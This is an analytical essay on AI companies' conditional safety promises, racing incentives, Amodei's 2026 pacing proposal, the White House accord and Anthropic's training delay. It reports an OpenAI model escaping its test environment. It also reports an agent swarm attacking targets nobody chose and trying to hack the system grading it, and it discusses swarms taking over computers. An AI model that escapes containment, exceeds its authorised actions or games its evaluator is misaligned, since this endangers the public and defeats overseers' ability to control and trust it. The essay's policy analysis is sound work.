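In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In principle, this removes the incentive to race because the company that is behind drops out. But OpenAI decides which projects share its values and how close they are to AGI, and a company has little reason to conclude that its strongest competitor qualifies.

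In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. GovAI has found that six AI companies weigh the risk of their models against what competitors' models already make possible.

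If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a firm that refuses them prevents little harm. This reasoning is sound for a single decision but causes trouble when every firm follows it. If each unsafe model can help with a random half of all criminal plots, one model enables 50% of plots and two enable 75%. Withdrawing either model would then lower the total by only 25 percentage points, because a quarter of the plots could use either one. Neither firm would count that quarter as harm caused by its own model.

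Six such models together enable 98.4% of plots, but removing any one of them would prevent only 1.6%, so each firm can truthfully report that its own contribution is tiny.

The same figures support Anthropic's complaint about acting alone. If one of the six firms improves its safeguards until its model helps with only 10% of plots, the total falls from 98.4% to 97.2%. If all six do so, the total falls to 47%. A careful firm may therefore be right that its sacrifice would achieve little, but a policy of permitting whatever adds little to the existing danger will never bring the total down.

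OpenAI's extra conditions slow this process but do not stop it. The most useful is the requirement to announce an adjustment, because other firms and regulators would then learn of it. The requirement to remain more protective than the rival only keeps OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards.

### What changed in the second half of 2026

For two and a half years, AI companies had mostly moved towards weaker or more conditional promises, but from August 2026 several took steps towards firmer ones.

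| Date | Step | What had changed | What had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | News that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment | Rivals had no duty to slow down too |
| 12 September | Amodei proposes pacing, and two rival chiefs back him | Faster progress and an attack by AI agents made the danger look greater | Firms could not check one another's progress |
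| 29 September | White House accord on safety controls | Firms agreed to outside audits | There was no binding law and no limit on speed |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next model | Outside evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic | Rivals were still free to continue |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had moved resources to safety after its model escaped. The company had learned something alarming about its own product, which is the simplest reason for a firm to become more cautious. It did not have a comfortable lead, and by one account a month later, Anthropic was winning the race. A profit-seeking firm might still have paused, because an escaped model also threatens the company responsible for it.

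Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI development. In January 2026 he thought it was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). Autocracies had since become no more likely to stop, but his estimate of the danger had risen.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for pacing frontier AI development. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared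 that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet. He said that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as though the OpenAI incident had been its own.

He also answered the objection that he had not supported the 2023 call for a pause. He wrote that researchers could have done little with the extra time in 2023, because the models could not yet act on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their dangers then to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to work on, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

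His argument depends on how quickly safety work reduces the danger. At 30% a year, as in the running example, a two-year delay removes 45% of the risk, but at 5% a year it removes about 10%.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of permanent access as employees, so they can watch how it trains its models as well as test the finished product. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access.

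Puel describes this as the first time a laboratory had promised unilateral measures without coordination, and calls the measures modest. The first claim overstates the novelty, since Anthropic's 2023 policy was unilateral and OpenAI had paused training in August. But permanent outside access was a different kind of promise. Earlier promises had failed partly because no company knew what the others were doing, and resident evaluators could tell them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm is tempted to break an understanding to go slowly because progress is hidden.

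Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, quickly supported the essay. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman accepted that moving effort to safety would require a sacrifice, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. This is the argument of a firm that fears a scandal at one company could turn the public against all of them. Endorsing the essay did not bind either company, however, and neither chief had yet accepted a limit that would apply to his company but not to its competitors.

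### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies agreed on safety standards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits and protections against AI gaining unintended access to other systems. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards.

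The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). It is therefore better at exposing breaches than at punishing them. Without a penalty, an audit can embarrass a company but cannot stop it, and companies that never signed face no audit. Responsible Care had the same weakness, but the nuclear operators' inspections did not.

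AI companies faced only a weak threat of regulation. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. At the same time, the vice president praised the government's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Companies that don't expect regulation have less reason to show that they can regulate themselves.

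The accord also sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model such a limit matters more than extra safety work. Trump instead used the event to back a rapid expansion of data centres. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei was more positive, later writing that the accord had called for industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

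### Anthropic's delay in November

In October Anthropic planned to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that the company was postponing pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. He said the delay would give the company time to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and "the quality of its alignment", according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Amodei said no particular security incident had prompted the delay.

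Other reports describe the step differently. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) calls it a delay to the model's release, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) calls it a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Holding back a finished model costs a company sales immediately, whereas starting training six weeks late reduces its income only when the next model arrives late.

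Either way, the delay is short. At the running example's rate of safety progress, six weeks would remove about 3% of the danger. In Gan's model, a racing laboratory that fell six weeks behind would lose about 4% of its future payoff, mostly because it would be less likely to win. However, Johnson reports that Amodei would extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. That makes the delay more like the original 2023 promise, which tied the company's speed to the state of its safeguards, than like a pause of fixed length.

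Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones. This targets the feedback that worried Amodei in September. If a new generation arrived every six months, the wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8%, but the percentage would be higher if AI shortened the cycle. The wait also gives evaluators 14 days to find problems before the model influences its successors.

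Judging by Anthropic's public explanation, none of the three scenarios in its policy had forced it to act. The main changes since February were in its view of the danger and its competitive position. A leader can more easily accept a six-week delay than a follower can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief, acknowledged that leading gives a company more influence over others' practices but also speeds up the field. He said Anthropic had several times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission.

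His essay asks for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Altman published his own essay within hours. He called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, but thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. A limit on capability that rises with confidence in safety resembles the moving threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Altman's company had not announced that it would stop at such a threshold if others went past it.

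### Who would gain from a slower race

Amodei's opponents have long accused him of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit his own company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom and accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects to Amodei being the one to propose a slowdown. When Amodei made the proposal, Anthropic was ahead in the race, had just had two profitable quarters in a row, was preparing to go public, and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf asks whether an industry in that position should be allowed to police itself.

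The September essay gives the charge some support. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The leading firm benefits from a rule that preserves everyone's position, even if the rule has no effect on safety.

Pacing rules can protect the leading company or help its rivals catch up, depending on what they limit. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a capability scale, its rival's scores 80, and each company could gain 30 points a year. A rule that allows everyone a gain of 10 points a year preserves the 20-point gap indefinitely. A ceiling of 110 next year constrains only the leader, so the rival catches up within a year. In his first essay, Amodei asked for limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress, which could become either kind of rule. The details of a future law would therefore show whether it restrains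 the leader to protect the public or shields the leader from competition.

Some of Anthropic's other choices count against the charge. It accepted evaluators and a delay before any rival had to do the same. Its policy also proposes that rules should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A cynic could answer that a company about to sell shares gives up little by making these gestures, and that a reputation for care attracts customers and recruits. Anthropic's motives are no easier for outsiders to judge than Google's were when it held back its chatbot.

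Karpf's question about who decides still applies even if Amodei is sincere. In every arrangement so far, AI companies have written the standards, judged whether they met them and kept the right to change them. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, so the companies cannot take his plan far on their own authority.

### The argument about China

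Developers have another reason to resist a pause. If American companies stop, Chinese ones may continue, which could put a more dangerous technology in the hands of an authoritarian state. Amodei still accepts part of this argument. In November he called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would slow the race among American companies while keeping export controls on the chips that Chinese developers need.

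This applies Anthropic's lead rule to countries. Democratic companies can slow down for roughly as long as they stay ahead, and export controls are meant to lengthen that time. The extra year or two that Amodei wants therefore requires either a lead longer than that over developers outside the agreement, or an agreement that includes them. If the lead is shorter, waiting for the American companies to reach their own agreement before approaching China would leave too little time. Amodei says, though, that the steps need not happen strictly in order, and he welcomed the government's plans for a hotline to report AI incidents to China.

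The argument that competition with China justifies less caution is weakest when the danger comes from the AI itself. AI agents that escaped and attacked computers everywhere would harm Chinese companies no matter who built them, so Chinese developers have their own reasons for caution. If the shared danger is large enough, it can be worthwhile for the leading developer to slow down even if its rival does not. The argument is stronger for dangers that a state could direct at others, such as cyberattacks it controls, because a less cautious developer may gain an advantage that its rival gives up.

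Verification remains the hardest part. American companies can invite evaluators into one another's offices, but Amodei has no comparable way to check a laboratory in an authoritarian country, and he considers this an unsolved problem.
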